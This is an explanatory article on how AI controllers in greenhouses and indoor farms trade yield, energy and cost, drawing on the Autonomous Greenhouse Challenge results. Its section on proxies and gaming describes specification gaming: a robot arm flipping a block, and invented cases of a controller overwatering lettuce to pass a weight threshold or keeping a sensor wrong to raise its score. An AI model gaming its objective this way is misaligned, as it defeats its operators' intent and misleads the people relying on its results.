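# Objective specification and gaming in AI-run greenhouses and indoor farms

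## What does it mean for an AI system to run a greenhouse?

Controlled environment agriculture is the growing of crops in greenhouses or closed indoor farms, where equipment regulates the climate, light and water. In a modern greenhouse, an on-site computer already opens the vents and runs the heating. A grower sets its targets for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and AI systems have begun to take over this task, first in research trials and now in some commercial greenhouses. In some set-ups the AI system also chooses the plant spacing and harvest date. To make these choices it needs a formula for success, usually some version of profit. A person has to write that formula, and nothing makes the system protect what the formula leaves out.

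Greenhouses are being automated with AI partly because skilled crop managers are scarce and farms have grown so large that it is difficult to follow every compartment in detail (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019, *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*).

Nearly all the public evidence from real plants comes from one competition, the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch university with research greenhouses at Bleiswijk, has run it since 2018, with the Chinese technology company Tencent among the sponsors. Five teams and a reference group each get a compartment of 96 square metres. The crop was cucumber in 2018, cherry tomato in 2020, lettuce in 2022 and, in 2024, dwarf tomato, a small potted plant that gives its whole harvest at once. The organiser's page, *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, announced a fifth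 edition for 2026. According to Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, nobody had published a test of autonomous control algorithms with full real-world data apart from the papers on the Challenge. Each team has only one compartment, so it is hard to say how much of a result was luck. Dutch growers ran the reference compartment in 2018, but the organisers ran it with their own algorithm in 2024, so the 2024 results contain no direct comparison with a human grower.

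### The equipment

A greenhouse by itself keeps out rain, wind, cold and some pests. Controlling the other growing conditions takes equipment, which uses energy. The compartments at Bleiswijk have the same kinds of equipment as a commercial high-tech greenhouse. Pipes along the floor supply heat; in 2018 a second set ran at crop height. Vents in the roof let out heat and damp air. Inside, a movable energy screen holds in warmth and a movable blackout screen blocks light. Lamps (high-pressure sodium in 2018, dimmable LEDs in 2024) add to the daylight. A dosing system releases carbon dioxide, which plants need for photosynthesis, and a fogging system raises the humidity. Drippers supply water and dissolved nutrients.

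These devices affect one another. Lamps warm the air, so a compartment that uses a lot of electricity for light needs less heat from the pipes. Vents opened on a sunny day to release surplus heat also let out carbon dioxide. Hemming and colleagues note that a target of 800 parts per million is then out of reach because the supply cannot keep up. The plants also respond on several timescales, with photosynthesis changing in less than a second and harvest weight over weeks. An AI system needs data, a model or rules written by an expert to handle what a grower learns to handle from experience.

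### From the goal to the valve

The 2024 algorithms made decisions like the following one, in which the temperatures are invented. The goal is net profit, the value of the crop minus a list of costs. The controller is the algorithm designed to maximise it. It runs on a remote virtual machine and receives the latest sensor readings, a weather forecast and an hourly photograph of the crop from above. It calculates that a warmer night would speed up ripening enough to pay for the heat, so it raises the heating setpoint from 17 to 19 °C. A setpoint is a target value for another machine to reach.

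LetsGrow, an online data platform, sends the setpoint to the climate computer, the on-site machine that operates the equipment and processes its instructions every five minutes. The climate computer compares the 19 °C setpoint with the actual air temperature, calculates how much heat the compartment needs, and warms the pipes. A measuring box at crop height in the middle of the compartment registers the change. LetsGrow sends the reading back to the controller, which calculates the next setpoint.

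The AI system in this arrangement chooses the climate, and an older, simpler machine operates the valves to try to produce it. The AI system controls some equipment more directly. It sets the lamps and screens as percentages, and it sets the number of seconds between one-minute shots of irrigation, each of which delivers 20 millilitres per pot. Some choices were off limits. In 2024 the blackout screen had to be open from 10:00 to 14:00, because the bumblebees that pollinated the flowers need ultraviolet light to find their hive, and local rules on light pollution required it to be shut from 20:00 to midnight.

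Links in this chain sometimes fail. Data arrived late several times during the 2024 trial. One simple protection was to write setpoints for the next several days, so the climate computer had values to follow if the connection dropped.

Much of the work remains manual. In 2018 greenhouse workers pruned leaves and fruit on weekly instructions from the teams, weighed the cucumbers, and measured how fast the stems grew. In 2024 the algorithms decided when to move the pots apart and when to harvest, then sent a message to the staff, who moved the pots. Staff also looked after the equipment, inspected the plants for insects and decided on biological pest control. Maree and colleagues left crop health and pests out of the algorithms' task, and note that both are difficult to quantify. "Running a greenhouse" therefore means deciding on climate, water, spacing and harvest date, while people still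 do the physical work and watch for problems.

### Three kinds of controller

The oldest controllers follow rules written by people. For example, the vents open when the air is warmer than the ventilation temperature, and the lamps switch off when the sun is strong enough. In a climate computer, the rule is often a proportional–integral–derivative formula, which bases each correction on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but they are only as good as the grower's knowledge of what the crop needs, which differs between varieties. Some systems labelled as AI also use them. Hemming and colleagues report that teams in a 2018 contest used expert rules to correct extreme decisions by their learning algorithms. The winning team, Sonoma, relied on a hand-written expert policy because the contest was too short for continuous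 learning.

Model predictive control replaces the fixed rule with repeated planning. The controller uses a model of the greenhouse to find the best series of actions over the coming hours or days, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. It can use weather forecasts and keep within hard limits. But as van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, the indoor climate changes within minutes while a fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. Planning that far ahead takes too much computation with a detailed model such as GreenLight, a tomato greenhouse simulator that tracks 27 quantities, compared with four in an older, simplified model. A controller that plans one hour ahead includes the full cost of heating in its calculation but none of the revenue from the fruit that the heat will help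 to grow, so it will save on heat unless this is corrected. One remedy is to compute a rough plan for the whole season in advance and use it to assign a monetary value to crop growth, which the controller can then include as income in its short-term plans.

Reinforcement learning does the hard computation in advance. The controller tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and over a very large number of attempts learns a policy, which maps situations to actions. In greenhouse research, this training takes place in a simulator before the controller is used on a crop. The trained controller can then respond quickly and still take into account consequences weeks away. The method has no built-in way to enforce limits, so the designer adds penalties for violations to the reward and has to tune their size. Policies can also do badly in weather unlike the weather they trained on. Because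 reinforcement learning and planning have different weaknesses, researchers have started to combine them. Van Laatum and colleagues used a learned policy to estimate longer-term value for a planner that looks only one hour ahead. On 25 weather records not used in training, the combination performed 54% better than the learned policy alone and 80% better than the planner alone. These results are encouraging, but each run covered a single simulated day, so the method has not been tested over a full season.

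### Why a simulator

The dwarf tomatoes grown in 2024 took 70 to 80 days from transplanting to harvest. A controller learning in a real greenhouse compartment would therefore get about five attempts a year, and it might ruin several of those crops. In a simulator, it can train on as many seasons as computing time allows without risking real plants.

For the 2018 contest, the organisers produced artificial training data with two linked models. The first, KASPRO, computes the indoor climate from the outdoor weather and the control settings. The second, INTKAM, uses that climate to compute how much the leaves photosynthesise each hour. It subtracts what the plant uses to maintain itself, divides the rest among roots, stem, leaves and fruit, and calculates when each fruit is ready to pick. The models assume that water and nutrients never run short, and they include no pests or diseases, so whatever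 a controller learns about profit in simulation comes from a simplified greenhouse. In 2024, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 4th edition*, entrants had to grow virtual tomatoes in the university's models to qualify for a compartment. The finalists then had KASPRO, a crop model and data from one preparatory crop to work with, and their algorithms got a single attempt with living plants.

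### Objectives, proxies and gaming

A controller's objective is the formula it maximises, including all its prices, weights and limits. Some things a grower cares about are hard to put into a formula because no sensor measures them. The objective then usually includes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the grower wants. For example, the market value of a potted dwarf tomato lies in its looks, but the organisers of the 2024 contest knew of no unambiguous way to score looks from an image, so they priced each plant by the weight and dry matter of its ripe fruit.

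A proxy is most reliable when nobody is optimising for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, after statistics that had been useful to central banks became unreliable once the banks adopted them as targets. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", a wording that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. The paper models the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and shows that the damage from optimising the proxy varies. In some conditions, pushing the proxy to extremes continues to improve the goal, even as the correlation between the two fades to nothing. In others, the discrepancy can reach far more extreme values than the goal can, so hard optimisation mostly increases the discrepancy, and in the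 worst case the goal falls to its minimum. Fruit weight may be a decent guide to the value of a plant that a grower has raised in the ordinary way, but it could be a much poorer guide once an algorithm is rewarded only for weight.

The result can be specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, a survey by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their cases, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The survey contrasts this with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Go experts, but it was exactly what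 the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell gaming from solutions the designers would want.

Greenhouses add another complication because their controllers depend on sensors that get wet, dirty and hot. Three invented cases illustrate the effect.

A controller lets the greenhouse get colder on windy nights than any grower would, then makes up for it with extra warmth on sunny afternoons, when heat is free. The crop responds to the average temperature, so it ripens on time and is as good as ever, and the gas bill falls. This is good optimisation, though the method may surprise the grower.

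Suppose a contract pays for every head of lettuce that weighs more than 250 grams on the day of harvest. A controller finds that heavy watering over the last two days makes underweight heads heavy enough to qualify. The scale is accurate and the heads meet the contract, but they go limp in the shop. The controller has exploited a gap between the stated goal and the intended one. It can do this without malice or any knowledge of shops, just by searching for high scores. Fixing the problem requires a contract that better reflects the intended goal.

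In the last case, the fan in the measuring box breaks, the sun heats the sensor, and the reading is four degrees too high. The controller opens the vents and chills the crop. Its objective was sound, and the mistake reduced its profit along with the harvest. This is measurement error, and replacing the fan fixes it. Measurement error and gaming can also occur together. A controller that learned to keep a sensor wrong because the wrong reading raised its score would be gaming its objective through the sensor.

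Telling good optimisation from exploitation is harder, because the difference depends on what whoever wrote the formula intended, and that intention may never have been recorded. A grower who only wanted to fill the contract would be satisfied with the lettuce.

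## How do yield, energy and cost pull against one another?

A greenhouse objective has to include a value for extra growth, because growing more usually takes more energy. This trade-off is complicated because nearly all the equipment has more than one effect.

### How one setting affects the others

Lamps speed up growth, and their warmth replaces some of the heat from the pipes. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, call heat and light partly interchangeable. But the lamps use more energy than they save in pipe heat. In 2020, the compartment with the most lamplight used 3.6 kWh less pipe heat per kilogram of tomatoes than one with much less lamplight, but 6.3 kWh more electricity. Lamps are worth using for heat only when the crop can also use the light.

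Heat from the lamps is a problem in a closed indoor farm. In *LightFARM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured faster photosynthesis in basil leaves at 26 °C under 500 micromoles of photons per square metre per second (µmol/m²/s) than at 30 °C under 600. If brighter lamps heat the room by those four degrees, the farm pays for more electricity and gets less growth.

Humidity encourages disease. Opening the vents lowers it but also lets out heat and carbon dioxide, so adding carbon dioxide raises yield more in winter, when the vents are closed. A controller can save energy by tolerating damp air. In 2020, one compartment that limited its venting used 12.9 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 33.0 in the growers' compartment. Similarly, *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes a team in the lettuce contest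 that vented little and had the highest carbon dioxide concentration, despite dosing little.

Warmth brings the harvest forward. Tomato plants in the 2020 contest formed 1.1 trusses (clusters of fruit) a week at an average of 19 °C and 1.47 at 24 °C. Photosynthesis hardly changes over that range, but the plant burns more sugar to maintain itself, so a warmer crop tends to have more but smaller fruits. The heat also costs money. Under the 2024 formula, a pipe 20 °C warmer than the air gives off 40 watts per square metre, which costs €0.0036 per square metre per hour.

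Dense planting spreads the cost of the building over more plants. Under the 2024 rules, basic equipment cost about €0.05 per square metre per day. That is a quarter of a cent per pot a day at 20 pots per square metre, and less than a tenth of a cent at 56. Heating and lighting costs per pot fall in the same way. But crowded plants shade one another, and their stems stretch as they compete for light.

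Petropoulou and colleagues developed a way to judge from photographs when to move lettuces farther apart. In an invented example, leaves cover 98% of the floor at 60 heads per square metre, and staff then halve the density. Coverage would fall to 49% if no leaves had overlapped, but it is actually 70%, so leaves amounting to 21% of the floor had been hidden under others. The new layout leaves 30% of the floor bare, which wastes more light than the overlap did, so staff moved the lettuces too early. The best time to move them is when the two losses are equal.

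### What an hour of lamplight costs

The 2024 figures allow a rough calculation of whether lamplight pays for itself. At full power, the lamps gave 200 µmol/m²/s and produced 3.2 micromoles of light per joule of electricity, so they drew 200 ÷ 3.2 = 62.5 watts per square metre, or 0.0625 kWh in an hour. An hour of lamplight cost €0.019 per square metre at the peak price of €0.30 per kWh, and €0.0125 at the off-peak price of €0.20. It added 200 × 3,600 micromoles, or 0.72 moles, of light per square metre.

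To turn light into fruit, the calculation needs the light use efficiency: the grams of fresh fruit that a crop produces per mole of light. Maree and colleagues measured values from 7.0 to 10.7 across the six compartments. An hour of lamplight then corresponds to between 5.0 and 7.7 grams of tomatoes per square metre. Dividing cost by weight gives the electricity bill for a kilogram of fruit:

| Light use efficiency | Fruit per lamp-hour | Electricity per kg, peak | Electricity per kg, off-peak |
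|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 g/mol (lowest) | 5.0 g | €3.72 | €2.48 |
| 8.4 g/mol (three compartments) | 6.0 g | €3.10 | €2.07 |
| 10.7 g/mol (highest) | 7.7 g | €2.43 | €1.62 |

Whether running the lamps is worthwhile depends on the price of tomatoes. The 2024 contest paid by the pot, but Hemming and colleagues valued 0.72 kg of the 2020 crop at €1.80, or €2.50 per kilogram. At that price, a crop with an efficiency of 8.4 earns 1.5 cents per lamp-hour. Lighting it loses money on a weekday afternoon, when the electricity costs 1.9 cents, and makes money after 23:00, when it costs 1.25 cents. The break-even tariff is €0.24 per kWh.

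The lamps' heat can reverse this result. On a cold evening when all of it replaces heat from the pipes, it saves up to 0.56 cents, and running the lamps for that hour is profitable even at the peak tariff. On a mild day, the vents have to let the surplus heat out, so it saves nothing.

The organisers raised the resource prices with each edition:

| Edition | Electricity, peak (€/kWh) | Electricity, off-peak (€/kWh) | Heat (€/kWh) | CO₂ (€/kg) |
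|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, cherry tomato | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 up to 12 kg/m², then 0.20 |
| 2022, lettuce | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0.12 |
| 2024, dwarf tomato | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Peak hours ran from 07:00 to 23:00 in both years, but only on workdays in 2024. At the 2020 peak tariff, the lamp-hour above would have cost half a cent and earned three times that. The ratio between the peak and off-peak tariffs also changed, so moving an hour of lighting from day to night halved its cost in 2020 but saved only a third in 2024.

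Whether cutting carbon dioxide saves money depends on its price. The compartment that dosed the most in 2020 used 11.7 kg per square metre, which cost €0.94. In the organisers' simulation, the deepest cuts to its supply lost €1.80 worth of tomatoes, more than all the gas had cost. At the 2024 price, the same gas would have cost €3.51, so cutting back might have made sense.

All the light use efficiencies above are averages, calculated by dividing the whole crop by all the light it received from the sun and the lamps. A controller deciding whether to run the lamps for one more hour needs the marginal yield, the extra fruit from that hour alone, which can be far lower than the average. Hemming and colleagues simulated two extra hours of lamplight a day, one week at a time. Around the tenth week after planting, this added about €0.10 per square metre to profit. It lost money in the first weeks,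 because young plants cannot use all the sugar they make, and again near the end, when sunlight was plentiful and tomato prices had fallen.

In Yu and colleagues' basil trial, the extra electricity used by fixed lighting produced about a third as much basil per kWh as the average. In each of two 12-day runs, they grew four plants under a fixed light level and four under a controller that used about 41% less electricity. The fixed lighting produced an average of 36 and 41 grams of basil per kWh in the two runs, but the electricity it used beyond the controller's total produced only 11 and 15 grams per kWh. If the same ratio held for the last hours of lamplight on a tomato crop, the break-even tariff would fall from €0.24 to roughly €0.08, and even off-peak lighting would have lost money in 2024.

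Light use efficiency also depends on how a grower delivers the light. *Continuous light at fixed daily light integral enhances lettuce growth* (2026) compares lettuces that received the same daily amount of light over either 18 or 24 hours. The plants under continuous light grew better, partly because they intercepted more of the light. A controller that assumes a fixed number of grams of growth per mole of light would not account for this difference.

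### Money, weights and limits

The competitions combine their goals by converting everything into money. In 2024 a kilogram of carbon dioxide cost as much as a kilowatt-hour of peak electricity, so a controller could compare the two directly. This helps because growers already think in these terms, and because the programmer can take the exchange rates from something like a market instead of inventing them.

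When a controller is scored only on profit, anything without a price counts as zero. The 2024 formula left out harvest labour, transport and insurance, among other things. Disease is harder to include because its cost is real but difficult to predict. Van Laatum and colleagues point out that a bad indoor climate can make a crop ill, and that their model has no link between disease and yield. Profit alone would therefore not have steered their controller away from such a climate. They subtracted penalties whenever temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide left an acceptable range, and scaled the penalties so that they would not outweigh the profit. The result is no longer purely a sum of money, because it depends on the scale they chose.

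Other designers score each goal and add up the weighted scores. Yu and colleagues' basil controller, for example, gives each possible lighting plan a penalty and favours the plans with the lowest. The penalty is 50 times the squared distance from a target rate of photosynthesis, plus 25 times the lamps' power, plus 1,000 times a term for overheating, plus a term for abrupt changes. The team tuned the weights in a simulator.

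This makes it possible to combine quantities that have no common unit, but the numbers 50 and 25 imply a price for basil that is hard for a grower to work out. The controller saved 41% of lighting energy, but the harvest was 12% smaller in one run and 15% smaller in the other. With electricity at €0.30 per kWh, the forgone light would have paid for itself only if basil sold for more than about €27 per kilogram in the first run, or €21 in the second. The objective includes neither the price of electricity nor the price of basil. The target rate of photosynthesis is the point where the light response curve bends most sharply, which depends on the leaves and their surroundings and stays the same when electricity becomes cheaper.

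A designer can also pursue one goal and set limits on the rest. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (2026) minimises energy use while holding the vapour pressure deficit fixed. This deficit measures how dry the air is, as the gap between the water vapour it holds and the most it could hold. Air at 20 °C and 57% humidity has the same deficit, about 1 kilopascal, as air at 25 °C and 68%, and the controller picks whichever combination takes less energy. But five degrees make a large difference to how fast a tomato crop develops, and the energy formula does not account for this as long as the temperature stays within set limits.

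A minimum yield suits a farm that has promised a delivery. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) simulated a vertical farm (an indoor farm with stacked layers of plants) that had to produce at least 8 kg of tomatoes per square metre at the lowest cost. A planner that ignored uncertainty about the crop missed the target in 62% of the runs in which it found a plan. The cheapest plan is predicted to yield exactly the minimum, so it leaves no margin for a crop that grows a little slowly. The paper's method required a 95% chance of success. It found an acceptable plan in 155 of 200 runs, and all 155 met the target. The typical cost was 24% above that of a planner with perfect foresight, or 14% when the method replanned every five days.

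A limit can hide how much it costs to meet, because it looks like a plain fact about the task. In the vertical farm, a ninth kilogram is worth nothing, while the last few grams needed to reach eight may be very expensive. Constrained optimisation provides a way to calculate this cost. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the extra cost of tightening that limit slightly. A grower who saw that number might decide to renegotiate the contract.

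### Pareto frontiers

A grower can also map what the greenhouse can achieve before choosing between goals. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Options off the frontier are wasteful whatever the grower's priorities, but choosing among those on it requires a judgement about which goals matter more.

*A Comparative Study of LED Lighting Control Strategies for Energy-Efficient Greenhouse Operations* (Ahmadi, Stallknecht and Mohammadpour Velni, 2026) compared six ways of running the lamps side by side in one greenhouse in Virginia. The trial took place between February and April 2026, with 72 lettuce plants under each method.

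| Lamp strategy | Electricity cost ($/m² per day) | Dry mass (g per plant) |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 0 | 0.448 |
| Low peak power, planned from 04:30 | 0.0715 | 1.252 |
| Low peak power, planned from 11:00 | 0.0738 | 1.264 |
| Planned from a sunlight forecast | 0.0807 | 1.531 |
| Simple catch-up rule, no forecast | 0.0858 | 1.302 |
| Always on | 0.2332 | 2.190 |

Of the six strategies, only the catch-up rule is off the frontier, because planning from a forecast cost less and grew more. With only two plots per strategy, the tiny difference between the two low-peak versions could easily be due to chance.

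The table also shows diminishing returns. Going from no lamps to the forecast strategy adds 13.4 grams for each extra dollar of daily cost. Going on from there to lamps that are always on adds 4.3. (The costs are per square metre and the weights per plant, so only the ratio between these figures means anything.)

A weighted score would never select some of the options on this frontier. Suppose a controller maximizes dry mass times a weight, minus the cost. In the table's units, it leaves the lamps off when the weight is below about 0.07, chooses the forecast strategy between 0.07 and 0.23, and leaves the lamps on all day above 0.23. It doesn't choose either low-peak strategy at any weight, although a farm with a weak grid connection might want one. A small change in the weight near either threshold can also switch the controller abruptly from one strategy to another.

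Ahmadi and colleagues rank the strategies by grams per dollar, with the forecast strategy first at 19.0 and the always-on lamps last at 9.4. This ratio is a reasonable summary of six experiments, but it would be a mistake to use it as a controller's objective. Sunlight alone grows 0.448 grams at no cost, so a controller could make the ratio arbitrarily high by barely switching the lamps on.

Other recent frontiers come from models. *A Model Predictive Control Approach to Dual-Axis Agrivoltaic Panel Tracking* (2026) traces the trade-off between harvest and electricity for solar panels above a crop by varying a single weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It assumes the season's weather is known in advance, so a real farm would probably do worse. *Population-Based Search Method Using Uncertainty-related Pareto Front for Robust Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) examines the trade-off between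 yield and the cost of heat, light and carbon dioxide in a greenhouse under uncertain weather. It uses the rate of photosynthesis in place of yield, assuming that the two are proportional. They are not proportional for the young tomato plants in Hemming and colleagues' simulation, so a controller working from such a frontier could pay for light that produces no extra fruit.

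## What did the first three greenhouse competitions reward, and how did the teams respond?

Net profit made up half the score in 2018 and 2020, and it decided the winner in 2022. The organisers rewrote the formula each time, and many of the teams' choices make sense only if you know which costs it included and which it left out.

### Cucumber, 2018

Net profit made up 50% of the 2018 score. Another 20% was for sustainability, which the organisers measured as the energy, carbon dioxide, water and pesticide used per kilogram of cucumbers. A jury awarded the remaining 30% for the algorithm's novelty, its ability to run without human help and how easily it would scale up.

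Net profit was the income from cucumbers minus the cost of young plants, electricity, heat, carbon dioxide, water and labour. A class A cucumber weighed more than 375 grams, had no defects, and sold for €0.30 to €0.40. The price changed weekly, and the teams learned it only as the season went on. Class B fruit, which was lighter or had a defect, sold for 15% less, and fruit under 300 grams earned nothing.

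The table gives the results in euros per square metre, from Hemming and colleagues.

| Compartment | Income | Electricity | All costs | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoma | 49.60 | 10.97 | 24.82 | 24.78 |
| Growers (reference) | 43.94 | 8.89 | 22.76 | 21.18 |
| iGrow | 42.95 | 8.68 | 22.92 | 20.03 |
| The Croperators | 42.82 | 10.91 | 25.67 | 17.15 |
| AiCU | 36.21 | 7.04 | 21.11 | 15.10 |
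| deep_greens | 31.88 | 9.35 | 24.50 | 7.38 |

Sonoma, a team from Microsoft Research and two universities, beat the growers by 17% in net profit and 6% in class A yield. The other four teams made less than the growers.

Sonoma assumed that more light means more cucumbers, so its algorithm ran the lamps as much as it could while keeping temperature and carbon dioxide from limiting growth. This made its electricity bill €2.08 higher than the growers', but its income was €5.66 higher. The higher income also came partly from having more stems, 3.3 per square metre to the growers' 2.5. Sonoma paid €1.00 less for its stems because it bought plants with two stems each.

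This optimised the stated goal well, but it depended on cheap electricity. If electricity had cost 2.7 times as much, the cost of the extra lamplight would have wiped out Sonoma's €3.60 lead. Between 2020 and 2024, the organisers raised their peak electricity price by a larger factor than that.

The formula left out the capital cost of the greenhouse and its lamps, since every compartment had the same equipment. The omission did not affect the ranking, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret. For example, if the equipment had cost €10 per square metre (an invented figure), Sonoma would still have been €3.60 ahead, but its lead would have been 32% instead of 17%.

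Sonoma also received the highest sustainability score, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers beat Tencent and Intel in autonomous greenhouse competition*, despite having the largest electricity bill of the six. The score used amounts per kilogram, and a bigger harvest spreads the same heat and water over more fruit. AiCU had the lowest electricity and heating bills, but its harvest was so small that it was not the best per kilogram on either. Dividing by weight makes sense if the aim is to feed people with less energy, but not if the aim is to cut a greenhouse's total consumption.

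The jury's share of the score mattered too. iGrow, a team from Tencent and a Chinese agricultural institute, earned less than the growers and €4.75 less than Sonoma. But *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020) reports that it received the highest mark for its AI strategy. It came second overall, and HortiDaily's *It's possible to grow more cucumbers via AI* describes Sonoma's lead as narrow.

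The less successful teams mostly lost money through poor growing decisions or technical faults:

- deep_greens kept its greenhouse very warm, probably to make the fruit develop faster. Its cucumbers took 13.4 days from flower to harvest, compared with 21.6 for AiCU, but each kilogram needed more than four times as much heat as the growers' did. In October its remote connection failed and the plants got very little water for several days.
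- AiCU had the densest crop, at 3.6 stems per square metre, but kept it cool and gave it little light. The plants could not feed all their fruit, and many cucumbers aborted, meaning that they stopped growing and died.
- The Croperators found small spots of fungal disease in November. On advice, they dried the air by opening the vents and kept the floor pipes at 40 °C or more to make up for the lost warmth. Their heating bill rose steeply. The formula counted this cost in full, but an outbreak that never happened does not appear in anyone's accounts.

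### Cherry tomato, 2020

The second competition kept the same division of points but changed how it calculated profit. The price of tomatoes now depended on their sugar content as well as the time of year. Labour cost €0.0085 per stem per day. Carbon dioxide cost two and a half times as much beyond the first 12 kilograms per square metre. The teams knew all the prices in advance.

All five teams made more profit than the growers. These figures are again in euros per square metre, from Hemming and colleagues:

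| Compartment | Income | Costs | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuTomatoes | 37.22 | 26.07 | 6.86 |
| AiCU | 35.27 | 25.04 | 6.27 |
| DIGILOG | 35.09 | 28.64 | 3.59 |
| IUA.CAAS | 33.00 | 25.36 | 3.35 |
| The Automators | 36.73 | 29.58 | 3.19 |
| Growers (reference) | 35.56 | 29.38 | 3.10 |

(Income minus costs is €2.86 to €4.29 more than the net profit. The difference is probably the cost of the young plants, at €2.20 each.)

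The growers had one of the three largest harvests, but they used the most heat per kilogram, and their tomatoes were low in sugar and sold for less. Near the end, just before they topped the plants (cut off the growing tips), they also made the expensive decision to let side shoots grow, doubling the number of stems to 8 per square metre. They wanted two more clusters of fruit from each stem.

At the labour price of €0.0085 per stem per day, the four extra stems per square metre cost €1.43 over the 42 days from topping to the last harvest. With tomatoes at €2.50 per kilogram, those stems had to produce 0.57 kilograms to cover their labour cost. Hemming and colleagues report that doubling the stems raised production and reduced profit. The growers finished €0.49 behind third place, so this decision may have put them last.

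Kees Stijger, one of the three growers, said that the planned final sprint had worked and that they had beaten their own forecast (Tiersma, 2020, *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*).

The labour charge is a proxy based on the number of stems, but the real work also depends on how many clusters staff have to prune and pick. The published prices include no separate charge for picking, so a team could lower its labour charge by growing more fruit on fewer stems. Some teams chose fewer stems with more fruit on each. DIGILOG had 351 tomatoes per stem, compared with the growers' 302. This might be sensible growing as well as a response to the formula, and we cannot separate the two from the results.

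The price of carbon dioxide rose above 12 kilograms per square metre, which may also have influenced how much teams used. The Automators used the most, at 11.7 kilograms, just below that threshold. This is weak evidence at most, because it comes from a single compartment and the organisers found in simulation that most teams had little to gain from more carbon dioxide even at the lower price.

The teams were also some way from the best possible score. The organisers ran a simulation that adjusted each compartment's weekly hours of lamplight until profit stopped rising. The adjustments raised simulated profit by €1.40 for AuTomatoes, the winner, and by €3.60 for AiCU, which had used the least lamplight. AiCU's gain would have been enough for it to win. Because the teams were still missing ordinary ways to earn money, it is less likely that they were exploiting obscure flaws in the formula.

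### Lettuce, 2022

In the third competition the algorithms had to run without human help, and the jury no longer awarded points for them in the final. Each team grew a practice crop from February and a second crop from May, and the team with the highest net profit on the second crop won. Two especially important changes to the profit formula were a charge for equipment such as lamps and screens, and a charge of €1 per square metre for each intervention in the software.

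A head of at least 250 grams sold for €0.50. One between 220 and 250 grams sold for €0.40, and lighter or visibly damaged heads earned nothing. To turn this into income per square metre, the organisers multiplied the price by the average plant density, which they calculated as

average density = D ÷ (1/density on day 1 + 1/density on day 2 + … + 1/density on day D),

where D is the number of days from transplanting to harvest. One divided by the density is the floor area that each head takes up, so the formula averages the area and then converts it back into heads per square metre.

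Suppose a team grows its lettuce for 10 days at 60 heads per square metre and 20 days at 30. The sum is 10/60 + 20/30 = 0.833, and the average density is 30 ÷ 0.833 = 36, whereas an ordinary average of the daily densities would be 40. If all the heads are class A, the income is 36 × €0.50 = €18.00 per square metre.

The competition's formula penalised delay too little. If the same team waits another 10 days, the average density falls to 34.3 and the income to €17.14, a loss of 5%. But a farm that replants after every harvest would produce 0.86 heads per square metre per day instead of 1.2, a loss of 29%. Some costs also rise with a longer cycle, which adds to the penalty for waiting. All five teams harvested the second crop late, but they may have misjudged the weight of the heads rather than responded to the formula.

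No team made a profit in the first cycle, according to Urban Ag News' *Artificial intelligence can grow a lettuce crop autonomously* (2022). Some crops had severe tip burn, which kills the edges of the leaves, and botrytis, a grey rot. There was more tip burn where light was strong and temperatures were high. Average head weight ranged from 138 to 320 grams, and some teams spent up to three times as much on electricity as the reference compartment. That compartment was kept at about 18 °C with little lamplight, and its lettuce grew more slowly but had very little tip burn and no rot.

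In the second cycle, three of the five teams cut their heating energy by between 80% and 97%. Most of this was probably due to the weather, as the first crop grew in late winter and the second in early summer. The results, from Petropoulou and colleagues, are in euros per square metre:

| Compartment | Income | Fixed costs | Heat, electricity and CO₂ | Interventions | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
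| Koala | 14.16 | 7.06 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 5.93 |
| Reference | 12.12 | 6.59 | 0.89 | – | 4.64 |
| DigitalCucumbers | 15.84 | 8.50 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| VeggieMight | 10.38 | 6.41 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| CVA | 12.16 | 7.85 | 0.84 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| MondayLettuce | 11.83 | 9.64 | 0.66 | 2.00 | −0.47 |

Energy and carbon dioxide together cost less than €1 in every compartment. The teams differed far more in income and fixed costs, so the results depended mainly on spacing, quality and the choice of equipment.

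Koala won without using any lamps. It gave the crop little carbon dioxide in the first weeks, kept the plants fairly close together and still produced a large share of class A heads. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the jury credited its use of the screens, which let in so much sunlight that its lettuce got more light than the crops of teams that used lamps. Kenneth Tran, Koala's captain, had also led Sonoma, which won in 2018 by using as much lamplight as it could. The best strategy had changed with the season and the costs. Lamps had supplied 50% to 88% of the light in the late-winter cycle, so doing without them then would probably have failed.

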